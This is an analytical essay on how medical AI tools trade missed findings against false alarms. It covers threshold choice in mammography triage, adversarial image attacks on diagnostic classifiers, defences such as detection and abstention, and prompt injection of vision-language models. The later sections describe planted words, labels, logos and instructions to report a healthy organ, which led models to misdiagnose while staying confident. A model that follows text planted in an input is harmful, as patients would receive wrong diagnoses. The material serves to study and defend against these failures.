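Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, object to assigning weights to false alarms and missed findings because such weights are hard to define and to justify economically or ethically. They prefer to show the consequences of each threshold. Using the Mirai model, they scored 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year, and compared two thresholds for removing cases from the radiologists' workload.

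| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms removed | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| False recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The threshold of 0.20 maximises Youden's index. Bernstein and colleagues chose 0.05 as the point where the software would cause no overall increase in missed cancers. They assumed that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining cases, but they stress that this figure is hypothetical. If it were 10%, the 0.05 threshold would cause about 17 additional missed cancers.

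A rule for choosing a threshold implies a weight for missed cancers even if none is stated. With cancer in 0.76% of examinations, Youden's index implies that leaving a cancer unread is as bad as making a radiologist read 131 normal mammograms. The rule of no additional missed cancers implies that no amount of saved reading could justify missing even one more. The US weight treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 162 false recalls. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 loses 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, which at that weight is as bad as 17,982 false recalls. It avoids 3,359 false recalls and saves 44,093 readings. The higher threshold is therefore better only if three saved readings are worth at least about as much as one avoided false recall. A hospital with a severe shortage of radiologists might accept that trade-off, though a woman whose cancer goes unread probably would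 not.

Recall and workload depend on specificity at the chosen threshold. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pool nine studies and estimate an average sensitivity of 73.3% and specificity of 92.4%. The 95% confidence interval for specificity, 86.8% to 95.8%, corresponds to a range of 416 to 1,307 false alarms among 9,900 women without cancer. Across the studies that compared recall with and without AI, the average change was small (ratio 0.95, interval 0.81 to 1.12). However, this average is a poor guide to recall in a programme whose threshold is badly set.

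### Errors that differ in severity

So far, every missed finding has had the same weight, although missing an aggressive cancer is worse than missing one that would never have caused symptoms. The problem is greater for language models, because an answer can be wrong in many ways. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. In 45 of the questions they had planted something that does not exist, such as an invented bracket system. They then sorted the errors into three tiers by what a clinician might do as a result:

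- Clinical errors, such as describing an invented treatment protocol, could change what happens to the patient. They appeared in 65 of the 500 answers (13.0%).
- Operational errors, such as giving specifications for an appliance that does not exist, could waste time and money. They appeared in 98 answers (19.6%).
- Epistemic errors, such as a citation that nobody can trace, make an answer harder to check. They appeared in 420 answers (84.0%).

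At least one unsupported statement appeared in 449 answers (89.8%). This rate ranged from 73% to 100% across models, but the rate of clinical errors ranged only from 10% to 16%, with no reliable difference between any two models. Ranking the models by total errors therefore mostly reflected how well they cited sources.

A severity-weighted error score multiplies the number of errors in each severity tier by a weight and adds the results. Suppose that in 100 answers one chatbot gives 90 untraceable citations and 10 invented protocols, and another gives 70 and 16. The second makes fewer errors, 86 against 100. But if an invented protocol is as bad as 20 untraceable citations, the first scores 290 and the second 390. The second has the worse score whenever an invented protocol counts for more than about 3.3 untraceable citations.

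Allaf and Ozcan devised the tiers after their main analysis, and nobody has validated them against harm to patients. Because of the planted falsehoods, the rates do not apply to ordinary questions. An answer that expressed any doubt could not count as an invented protocol, so a chatbot that hedged everything would do well on this measure. The tiers would not penalize it even if its caution led clinicians to ignore good advice.

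### Who sets the weight

Patients suffer most of the harm from false alarms and missed findings, so they seem to have the strongest claim to set the weight between them. Vickers and colleagues (2016) agree that patients should take part in decisions about their own care, but argue that a study of a model needs only a reasonable range of weights, which a doctor can supply. Their example is an imagined urologist who would not biopsy a man whose risk of high-grade cancer was below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He doubts that many men would refuse a biopsy if their risk was above 20%. His range of 5% to 20% corresponds to weights from 19 down to 4.

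Critics can object that the relative weight given to false alarms and missed findings is subjective, so researchers can calculate net benefit across a range of weights and plot the results as a decision curve. If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, the exact weight doesn't affect which model is best. The range itself still depends on what a doctor assumes patients want.

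An insurer that saves money on every unread mammogram has a reason to favour a higher threshold for reading than a clinic that earns money from each reading would. According to the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network, one economic model of AI in mammography found that payers could save $412,500 a year if they paid nothing extra for the software, while revenue could fall by up to $46,300.

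The maker often sets the threshold before the software reaches a hospital. This is defensible because the maker has tested the product at that threshold and regulators may have approved it on those results. But the maker doesn't know how common the disease is at a particular hospital or how many radiologists work there. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that setting a threshold is a policy decision for several parties that should consider patients' preferences, staffing, the law and the institution's tolerance of risk. They don't explain how to settle disagreements between those parties.

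### One weight for all patients

UroToday's *AUA 2017*, a report on a lecture by Vickers, gives an example in which a doctor accepts four unnecessary biopsies per high-risk cancer found in older men and 20 in younger, healthy men. The younger men have more years to lose from a missed cancer. Fan and colleagues make a similar point about breast screening, where a single weight does not account for differences in breast density, type of lesion and risk.

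The usual reply, that a model is safe to recommend if it does best across the whole range of reasonable weights, works for choosing between models but doesn't help much with a common shift. In the example of 10,000 people, a patient with a weight of 20 is better off after the downward shift, one with a weight of 60 prefers the original system, and one with a weight of 100 is better off after the upward shift. The targeted shift is the only one that all three would consider bad.

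A hospital could instead give each patient a calibrated risk and let the patient and doctor apply their own threshold. This is practical for a man deciding about a biopsy, but much less so for a screening programme that must sort thousands of mammograms before anyone has spoken to the women. Such a programme needs a common threshold, and therefore a common weighting of false alarms against missed findings. A decision curve can't supply that weighting. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues call picking a threshold from the curve a fundamental misunderstanding, because the relative harms have to be settled first.

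### Alert fatigue

All these calculations give each false alarm the same weight, however many there are. Fan and colleagues explicitly assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on how often it occurs. Alert fatigue violates that assumption because people who receive many false alarms begin to ignore alarms in general, so false alarms lead to missed findings later.

In the example, the original system raises 1,723 alerts, of which about one in ten is correct. After the upward shift it raises 3,211, of which about one in 17 is correct. Suppose clinicians acted on every correct alert before the shift but wrongly dismissed one in ten of them afterwards. They would miss about 19 ill people whom the system had flagged, which would cancel the gain in sensitivity. The 1,469 extra false alarms would remain, so a shift that had looked beneficial at a weight of 100 would be harmful at any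 weight.

It is uncertain how often false alarms cause fatigue. Ciurescu and colleagues report that the computer-aided detection software of the early 2000s put many false marks on mammograms, and that in a large study of community practice it did not improve accuracy and made some measures worse. Fatigue could explain that result, but so could marks that drew radiologists' attention to the wrong part of the image.

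A hospital could allow for alert fatigue by treating each false alarm as more harmful, which lowers *w*. That would favour a higher threshold, but it would hide that part of the harm falls on people who are ill. It seems better to count every wrongly dismissed alert as a missed finding and to calculate net benefit for the software and the clinician together.

Fewer alarms would not necessarily make clinicians more accurate. Bernstein and colleagues expect that radiologists who read fewer mammograms, a larger share of which show cancer, may find more of the cancers but may also recall more healthy women. Vickers and colleagues noted in 2016 that net benefit assumes people act on the threshold they have chosen, but that an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. They suggest supplementing the calculation with studies of what doctors do when they have the model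 and what happens to their patients.

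## Experiments with altered images and signals

Most experiments on adversarial inputs have the same design. Researchers train a classifier, run it on clean test images and count its errors. They then alter the same images within a limit, such as a maximum change per pixel, run the classifier again and recount the errors. The patients, the model and the threshold stay the same, so any change in the number of errors comes from the alteration.

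The design also works for signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's voltage over time. A ten-second recording from 12 leads, with 500 measurements a second from each lead, contains 60,000 numbers, slightly more than the 50,176 pixels in the small images that many researchers use. Tiny changes to each measurement can therefore add up in an ECG as they do in an X-ray, though the size of the effect depends on the model.

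### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model and can compute which changes to an image move the model's score most. Finlayson and colleagues used such attacks on models that detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.6% to 94.9%. The attacks reduced both accuracy and AUC to zero on all three tasks. The models missed every diseased case and flagged every disease-free one, so sensitivity and specificity were also zero.

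Few outsiders would have a hospital's model, so they would need a black-box attack, which works without it. The attacker often trains a substitute for the same task, alters images until they mislead the substitute, and submits them to the real system. Using a substitute with the same architecture as the target, Finlayson and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. They argue that medicine is especially exposed because most successful medical models adapt one of a few networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. An attacker can therefore guess the target's architecture.

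Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested how well attacks work when the attacker's substitute model differs from the target. They point out that earlier medical studies had trained the substitute on the same data as the target, which an outsider could not do if a company kept its data private. They trained target models on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, then attacked them using substitutes that had less and less in common with the target. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range. The table gives the average AUC for models trained from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining.

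| The attacker's substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other patients' data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other patients' data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half as much of the other patients' data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

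An attacker with a poor substitute model did much less damage, especially on retinal photographs, but pre-training on ImageNet removed much of that protection. When the target and substitute were both pre-trained and then trained on the same medical data, the target's AUC on retinal photographs fell from 0.94 to 0.00 if they shared an architecture and to 0.24 if they did not. Training the substitute on other patients' data did not reliably prevent this. The AUC of a pre-trained retinal model trained on a small set of images fell from 0.88 to 0.13, although the substitute was not trained on any of those images.

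Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of systems at risk disclose less about their design and rely less on standard components such as pre-training. The second measure can considerably reduce performance. On unaltered retinal photographs, the AUC was 0.94 with pre-training and 0.86 without it. For models trained on the small set, it was 0.88 with pre-training and 0.61 without it. This loss would affect all patients, even if no one ever attacked the system. The recommendation therefore applies only if performance does not fall significantly.

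These attackers could not submit trial images to the target and see its outputs. An employee who can run the software can do this with any image, so the results may understate what an insider could do.

### What accuracy and AUC leave out

Many experiments report only accuracy or AUC, which don't show how many findings the model missed or how many false alarms it raised. In one control test, Finlayson and colleagues covered part of each image with a piece of another real image, chosen to suggest the wrong diagnosis. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to random ranking. This would happen if about 92% of the X-rays were normal and the model labeled nearly all of them normal. Sensitivity would then be close to zero despite the high accuracy.

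The AUC does put a limit on the operating point. Suppose someone picks one diseased and one disease-free case at random. The chance that the system flags the diseased case and clears the other is sensitivity times specificity. Whenever this happens, the diseased case has the higher score, so

sensitivity × specificity ≤ AUC

This limit is loose. An AUC of 0.56, as in the third row of the table for retinal photographs, is compatible with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 100%, or the reverse. It is also compatible with almost 75% for both, or with much lower values for both. A hospital would have to respond quite differently to each.

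### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, count false positives and false negatives separately. The team, based mainly at the University of Pittsburgh, trained a classifier on mammograms and tested it on 74 images with cancer and 364 without. They also trained two networks to alter the images, one to remove cancerous tissue from the images that showed it and the other to insert it into the rest. The classifier's threshold was 0.5 for both the original and the altered images.

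| | Images with cancer | Images without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 74 | 364 |
| Correct before alteration | 44 (59.5%) | 319 (87.6%) |
| Of these, reversed by alteration | 42 | 209 |
| Of these, still correct | 2 | 110 |
| Wrong before alteration | 30 | 45 |

The results do not include the classifier's verdicts on the 75 images in the last row after alteration. Sensitivity was between 3% (2 of 74), if the classifier still got all 75 wrong, and 43% (32 of 74), if it now got them all right. Under the same two assumptions, specificity was between 30% (110 of 364) and 43% (155 of 364). These figures count a verdict as correct only if it matches the patient's true state.

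The AUC limits how high sensitivity could have been on the altered images. Zhou and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.82 on the original images and 0.94 on the altered ones, but they had swapped the labels for the altered images, so that an image with its cancer removed counted as negative. Measured against the patients' true state, the AUC on the altered images was 1 − 0.94, or 0.06. Allowing for rounding, sensitivity times specificity was then at most 0.065. Since specificity was at least 30%, sensitivity was at most about 20%, or 15 of the 74 images.

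Among 10,000 people of whom 100 have cancer, the original error rates would give 41 missed findings and about 1,220 false alarms. Altering every image would raise these to 80 to 97 missed findings and about 5,700 to 6,900 false alarms. Flagging people at random would do better, because sensitivity and specificity would then add up to 100%, which is more than they do on the altered images.

These rates are per image, and each woman in the study had up to four images. A clinic that recalled every woman with at least one flagged image would find a higher share of the cancers than the per-image rates, and would also recall a higher share of healthy women.

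Removing cancer reversed 95% of the correct verdicts and inserting it reversed 66%. These proportions depend on the threshold, so they are not evidence that hiding cancer is easier than faking it. At the threshold of 0.5, the classifier already missed 41% of the unaltered cancers. At a lower threshold, it would have classified more of the altered images as cancer, both those with cancer removed and those with cancer inserted.

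It is also debatable whether the classifier made a mistake, since its output was wrong for the patient but arguably often right for the altered image. Any competent reader should flag a mammogram if a network has added a convincing tumour to it, and the five radiologists in the study recognised only 29% to 71% of the altered high-resolution images as fake.

Zhou and colleagues consider realistic changes to tissue harder to catch than invisible noise, because with noise a radiologist may notice that the software's verdict does not match the image. Bortsova and colleagues think attackers are more likely to use noise, because realistic changes are hard to produce and control. Which consideration matters more depends on whether anyone looks at the image after the software has processed it. If the software removes low-risk mammograms before a radiologist sees them, an attacker who wants to hide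 a cancer does not need to make the image look healthy.

### One alteration for many images

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) tested alterations that a specialist could not see. Their classifier detected tumour cells in small patches of breast tissue with an AUC of 0.96. They took 20 tumour patches that it had classified correctly and altered each one until it gave the wrong answer. A pathologist who did not know the answers then judged two copies of every original and altered patch. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the 20 originals in one set of copies and 18 in the other, and in 18 of the 20 altered patches in both sets. The tumours were still visible, so the errors were clearly the model's.

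These attacks needed a separate calculation for each patch. Foote and colleagues also computed a single pattern from the training images and added it to patches that the model had not been trained on. With the pattern added, the model missed 319 (85%) of the 376 tumour patches it had previously flagged. An attacker could compute such a pattern once and apply it to every new image.

However, they tested the pattern only on tumour patches. A test on healthy patches would have shown whether the pattern lowers their scores too. If it does, a lower threshold could correct part of the effect.

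### A small audit from 2026

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, examined a chest X-ray model with primary care in Nigeria in mind. They adapted a standard pre-trained network with 600 images and tested it on 150, with 50 each from people with COVID-19, people with another pneumonia and healthy people. A white-box attack that changed each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%.

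The sample is large enough to show that accuracy fell, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after the attack, 54.2% to 69.8%, is well below the original accuracy. But the sample is too small to estimate the rate of each type of error precisely. The model correctly classified 39 of the 50 healthy people before the attack and 21 afterwards, so specificity dropped from 78% to 42%, but the confidence interval around 42% runs from about 29% to 56%.

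Sensitivity fell much less if any lung disease label counts as a finding. Of the 50 altered COVID-19 images, the model labelled 36 correctly, 13 as the other pneumonia and only one as healthy. It labelled 35 of the 50 images of other pneumonia correctly, and the remaining 15 may have been labelled as COVID-19 or as healthy. Sensitivity was therefore between 84% and 99%. Confusing the two diseases can lead to the wrong treatment, but the patient is still identified as ill. The headline figure of 62.0% counts confusing the two diseases and missing disease altogether as equal mistakes.

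Accuracy also depends on the share of people who are ill, which was two-thirds in this test. If the only question is whether a person has a lung disease, the model was right on about 70% to 80% of the altered images. In a clinic where 5% of the people X-rayed had a lung disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make it right about 44% to 45% of the time, because most patients would be healthy and the model would wrongly flag more than half of those.

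The attack was probably not the strongest possible. When Gabriel and Yusuf doubled the limit on the changes, accuracy rose slightly, to 64.0%. An attacker allowed larger changes can still use smaller ones, so a well-designed attack should do at least as much damage under the looser limit. This attack calculated its changes in a single step and evidently missed more damaging ones.

The size of a pixel change is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. In a control experiment, Bortsova and colleagues took the pixel changes computed for an attack and shuffled them randomly across the image. On retinal photographs, the AUC was 0.86 for clean images, 0.44 with the original attack, and 0.85 with the shuffled changes. This result casts doubt on Gabriel and Yusuf's suggestion that clinics may already be seeing failures of this kind because scanner calibration and image compression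 alter pixels by similar amounts.

The effect of a new scanner is harder to predict because the changes it makes to images are not random. Only a test on images from that scanner can show how much those changes shift the scores. The audit also provides little evidence about commercial products, which companies usually train on far more than 600 images.

### Ink on the skin

The surgical ink experiment described earlier applied the same design to an unusual input. The ink lowered specificity by 38 percentage points, close to the 36-point drop in the chest X-ray audit, although nobody had searched for a mark that would mislead the model.

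The ink tended to raise scores, so its effect resembled a common shift. It led to one more detected melanoma and 41 more false alarms in a test set where 18% of lesions were melanomas. If 2% of 10,000 lesions were melanomas, the same rates would lead to about nine more detected melanomas and about 3,750 more false alarms, or more than 400 for each additional melanoma detected. The increase in detected melanomas is also much less certain than the increase in false alarms, because it rests on one of 23 melanomas.

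Whether researchers notice such a problem depends on what their test set contains. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the researchers kept photographs with surgical marks because every lesion needed removal and none was benign, so the marks could not cause false alarms on harmless moles. They acknowledge that surgeons might still be more likely to outline the more suspicious-looking melanomas. A model could then learn to recognise the outline instead of the disease.

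### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds altered images with the correct labels to the training data. *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (Zhou, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tests this method on a model that compares a woman's current mammogram with her previous one. The data came from 293 women with breast cancer and 297 without. The attacker did not have this model and designed the attacks using a substitute model that used only the current mammogram.

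| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on clean images | 0.704 | 0.685 |
| AUC under the strongest attack | 0.205 | 0.548 |

The loss of 0.019 in AUC on clean images is small and could be chance, because the AUC varied between repeated tests with a standard deviation of 0.054 for ordinary training and 0.033 for adversarial training. The gain under attack is much larger, but the adversarially trained model's AUC of 0.548 is still barely better than guessing. The attack in effect made the ordinary model rank patients backwards, so a hospital could not safely use either result.

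Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the model and someone alters all the images at a few of them. If the measured figures are right, adversarial training lowers AUC by 0.019 at each unaffected hospital and raises it by 0.343 at each affected one. It therefore raises the average AUC across the group only if more than about 5% of the hospitals are affected. The experiment gives no sensitivity or specificity, so it is unclear how any loss would divide between missed findings and false alarms.

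### Detecting altered images

Another defence leaves the model unchanged and tries to detect altered images before anyone relies on the result. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add weak random noise to each image and compare the model's scores before and after. Noise usually changes the score of a clean image only slightly, but it tends to disrupt an attacker's carefully arranged changes and move the score back towards its value before the attack. If the score moves by more than a set amount, the system reports the image as altered.

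A method for detecting altered images was tested on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four types of attack. On average, it detected 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. These averages cover only images that the network had originally classified correctly and attacks that then succeeded. When all 624 chest X-rays were included for one network, the detection rate was 86.1%. This figure includes failed attacks, which are harder to detect but do less harm.

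A detector has its own operating point, and its 3.0% false-positive rate matters most when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images are altered, the detector catches about 95 of them and wrongly flags 297 clean ones, so roughly one in four flagged images is altered. If only one image is altered, it wrongly flags about 300 and correctly flags at most one. Staff would have to examine every flagged image, and they might stop looking carefully after several hundred false reports.

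The false reports would also be spread unevenly among patients, because random noise has more effect on images that the model classifies with low confidence. When the researchers kept only the chest X-rays that the model had classified with high confidence, the share of clean images reported as altered fell from 3.0% to 1.8%. Patients with borderline scores would therefore see more delays, though they probably benefit most from a prompt second opinion.

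Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that an attacker cannot adapt to their detection method because it is hard to design changes that survive random noise, but they did not test this against an attacker who knew about the detector. Their iterative attacks stopped as soon as the verdict changed, which probably left many altered scores so close to the threshold that a little noise could push them back. An attacker who continued would move the score further, and the noise might not reverse it. Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers can easily evade several existing kinds of detector if they take the detector into account.

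Hospitals could also detect alterations without using the model's scores. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the imaging device store a digital fingerprint of each picture when it is taken. If someone later changes even one pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches. This would not affect sensitivity or specificity on unaltered images, but it would require changing equipment and agreeing on a standard. It would not detect alterations made before the picture is taken, such as a patch on the lens or ink on the skin.

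### Refusing uncertain cases

Abstention means the system gives no result and passes the case to a person. In theory, it can protect against both adversarial and unusual inputs, because the system only has to detect when its output is uncertain. Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*, trained networks that measure the uncertainty of every answer and abstain when it is above a limit. The networks classified very small images by type of bowel tissue, type of skin lesion, or abdominal or chest organ. These tasks have many possible answers, so the results are accuracies rather than pairs of sensitivity and specificity.

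In tests with random noise, the networks rejected an average of 51% to 53% of the images, and accuracy on the rest was 16 to 24 percentage points higher than on the full set. The table shows the results at the strictest fixed limit.

| Images | Accuracy on all images | Refused | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, clean | 84% | 50% | 97% |
| Skin lesions, clean | 73% | 61% | 94% |
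| Organs, clean | 90% | 46% | 99.7% |
| Bowel tissue, heavy random noise | 35% | 86% | 93% |
| Bowel tissue, weaker attack | 49% | 69% | 67% |
| Bowel tissue, same attack at twice the strength | 21% | 57% | 31% |

Even with clean images, the networks refused about half of all cases. Out of 100 clean images of bowel tissue, the network originally got 84 right and 16 wrong. With abstention, it answered 50 and got 48 right and two wrong. It avoided 14 errors but withheld 36 correct answers, and a person would have to examine all 50 refused images. A looser limit reduced refusals to 36%, with 96% accuracy on the rest. At either limit, a hospital that bought the software to save its specialists' time would lose much of that benefit.

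Abstention worked well under heavy random noise. The network abstained on 86% of the images, and its remaining answers were nearly as accurate as on clean images. If a camera fault caused such noise, staff would soon notice that the software was not answering for most images.

The attacks were harder to handle. When the attack doubled in strength, accuracy on all the images fell from 49% to 21%, but the share the network refused also fell, from 69% to 57%. Of every 100 altered images, it answered 43 and got about 30 of those wrong. The stronger attack had changed more answers and made the network more certain of many wrong ones. Similarly, in Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attacks on medical images, the models' average confidence rose to 100% while every answer was wrong, so a rule that refuses only uncertain cases would have let those answers through.

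## Experiments with altered text and images given to language models

To measure a chatbot's implied operating point, researchers give it cases whose true diagnosis they know, ask for a verdict on each, and count the missed findings and false alarms. They have to ask about each case more than once, because a language model's output is partly random and its verdict on the same image may change.

The results of these experiments depend on how researchers question the model. In most studies, the model must choose from a short list so that researchers can count its answers, whereas in ordinary use the same model might hedge or ask for more information. The company that runs the model can also update it, which may shift the operating point even if the hospital changes nothing.

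### One word added to a skin image

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, general-purpose vision-language models that accept both images and text. In April 2026 they showed each model 52 dermoscope pictures, three times each, through the ordinary web interfaces. The pictures were of 26 invasive melanomas and 26 benign moles, all diagnosed by tissue examination. The table gives the majority verdicts on the unaltered pictures.

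| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4% | 100% | 22 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 76.9% | 16 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.5% | 65.4% | 10 of 26 | 9 of 26 |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 each classified 30 of the 52 lesions correctly, but their errors would affect patients very differently. If 200 of 10,000 lesions were melanomas, Gemini would miss 169 of them and raise no false alarms. GPT-5.4 would miss 123 and raise about 2,260 false alarms, or 49 for each melanoma it found beyond Gemini's total. Claude would miss 77 and raise about 3,390 false alarms.

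These projections are rough. With only 26 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's sensitivity runs from 42.5% to 77.6%. Many of the benign moles were atypical, which makes them hard to tell from melanoma, so the false-alarm rates might be lower among ordinary moles.

Answers differed between the three rounds for 15% to 25% of the unaltered pictures, so the number of "malignant" answers a picture receives can serve as a crude score. Gemini's published accuracy and agreement figures imply that 14 of its 156 answers were "malignant" and that all 14 were spread over nine melanomas. The majority rule flags four of those nine. Flagging a lesion after a single "malignant" answer would have found all nine, raising sensitivity from 15% to 35% with no false alarms. Güler and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it might do worse on new pictures, but it would give users a crude threshold.

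The researchers then tried prompt injection, which means adding text to an input so that a language model treats it as an instruction or as evidence. They inserted one word naming the wrong diagnosis, either in small type in a corner of the image, in the metadata (descriptive information stored in the image file), or in both.

All three methods reduced specificity to zero in all three models. Sensitivity also fell to zero, except that GPT-5.4 still recognised one melanoma (3.8%) when the word was only in the picture. Of the 1,404 individual answers about altered pictures, four were right.

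This is a worst case because the word always contradicted the true diagnosis, so an attacker would have to know which patients had melanoma. Güler and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the harm a single word can do. It corresponds to a targeted shift in scores.

The models' diagnoses matched the planted word nearly every time, so the operating point depends on which patients get which word. If the models follow a correct word as readily as a wrong one, an attacker who knows nothing about the patients could raise sensitivity to about 100% and lower specificity to about zero by adding the word for cancer to every picture. Adding the word for a harmless mole would do the reverse. Either choice resembles a shift common to all patients, and the damage depends on the model's original operating point. Gemini originally found only four melanomas, so adding the harmless word to every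 picture could make it miss only four more, but adding the cancer word would create 26 false alarms.

The models rated their own confidence from 0 to 100, and the average ratings either rose or barely changed, so a user would have had little warning.

| | Average confidence, unaltered | Average confidence, altered | Pictures with differing verdicts, unaltered | Pictures with differing verdicts, altered |
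|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 86.5 to 89.4 | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 75.3 to 82.4 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 66.3 to 71.4 | 23.1% | 0% to 1.9% |

Repeating the question, a natural way to check a chatbot, would have made the wrong answer look more reliable here. A rule to abstain when confidence is low or answers disagree would have let nearly all the errors through.

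The rest of each reply also showed little sign of the planted word. The models had to state the patient's age, sex, skin type and family history, among other things, and the share of correct answers fell only from 45.9% to 44.3% when the word was present. The models gave a family history with or without the word, although a picture of a mole cannot show one. Only the estimates of lesion size got noticeably worse, with 53.2% close to the true size instead of 60.5%.

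Güler and colleagues recommend that software remove metadata and check for text in the image before passing the image to a model, but they tested neither measure. They also could not see how the web interfaces pass metadata to the models, so a hospital that connects to the same models another way might get a different result.

### Labels that are usually right

Medical images often contain text that no attacker added. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *A pen mark is all you need*, surveyed five German pathology institutes and found pen marks on 18.1% of the glass slides. Two-thirds of the marked slides, or about 12% of all slides, had readable text. In a large public research collection, 11.6% of slides had marks, from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Like the surgeon's ink on a mole, these notes are unusual rather than adversarial inputs.

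The researchers gave 42 slides with a correct handwritten label, a wrong one or none to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models had to give the stage of a bowel tumour, count the lymph nodes that contained breast cancer, or name the mutation in a thyroid cancer. Each task has more than two possible answers, so the results are accuracies.

Without a label, the models' average accuracy was 52% for tumour stage, 31% for lymph nodes and 64% for mutations. Every model scored 0% with a wrong label. With a correct label, the two Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

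A model that copies a pathologist's note on a slide will usually look accurate, because the note is usually right. If the notes were right 95% of the time, the model would be right on 95% of the labelled slides, far more often than when it examined the tissue itself. But it would be wrong whenever the pathologist was wrong, which is when a second opinion is worth having. Copying labels can also inflate test results. If 12% of the slides in a test had the correct answer written on them, a model that copied those answers and was right on 52% of the unlabelled slides would score about 58%.

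Adding a logo to a slide changed the models' answers. The researchers invented a national prostate cancer centre and a national ovarian cancer centre, put one or the other logo on slides of both cancers, and asked the models to choose the cancer from five options. Depending on the model, accuracy was 18% to 43% without a logo, 90% to 100% with a matching logo, and 0% to 9% with a misleading one. The models should have given the tissue more weight than the logo, although it is reasonable to expect a prostate centre to examine mostly prostates.

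The models may rely on text partly because they get so little information from the image, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the skin experiment they did only slightly better than chance, so any further evidence might change their answers, just as a small shift can move a score across a nearby threshold. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right thyroid mutation on 93% of the unlabelled slides and on none of those with a wrong label.

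Clusmann and colleagues also told the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks because these might be misleading. Accuracy with wrong labels still stayed below 7% for all three models. Asking the models to report suspicious or conflicting inputs was also unreliable, since they flagged slides with wrong labels significantly more often than unlabelled slides only in the mutation task.

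### Instructions to overlook a tumour

Besides adding false evidence such as a label, an attacker can plant a command. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used 18 images of cancers and added an instruction to report a healthy organ. They put the instruction in the typed request, in the image itself, or in another image that came just before it. Nine of the patients had liver lesions, and an earlier version of the paper, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024), covers only those nine. The table shows how often the models missed the lesion.

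| | Liver, no injection | Liver, injection | All 18 cancers, no injection | All 18 cancers, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 70% | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 57% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 89% | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 26% | 61% | 41% | 92% |

Three of the four models had the same miss rate after injection in both versions, although the number of answers used to calculate two of those rates doubled. The versions share patients, so one does not independently confirm the other.

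The real effect may be somewhat larger than the table shows. If a model replied that it had ignored a finding because of an instruction, the researchers counted that as harmless, since a reader would notice. But every image showed a cancer, so the experiment measured only sensitivity. An instruction to report a healthy organ would presumably make the models clear more healthy patients too. The injection may therefore have made the models more likely to give the all-clear to sick and healthy patients alike, and without healthy images we can't tell how much of their ability to distinguish the two remained.

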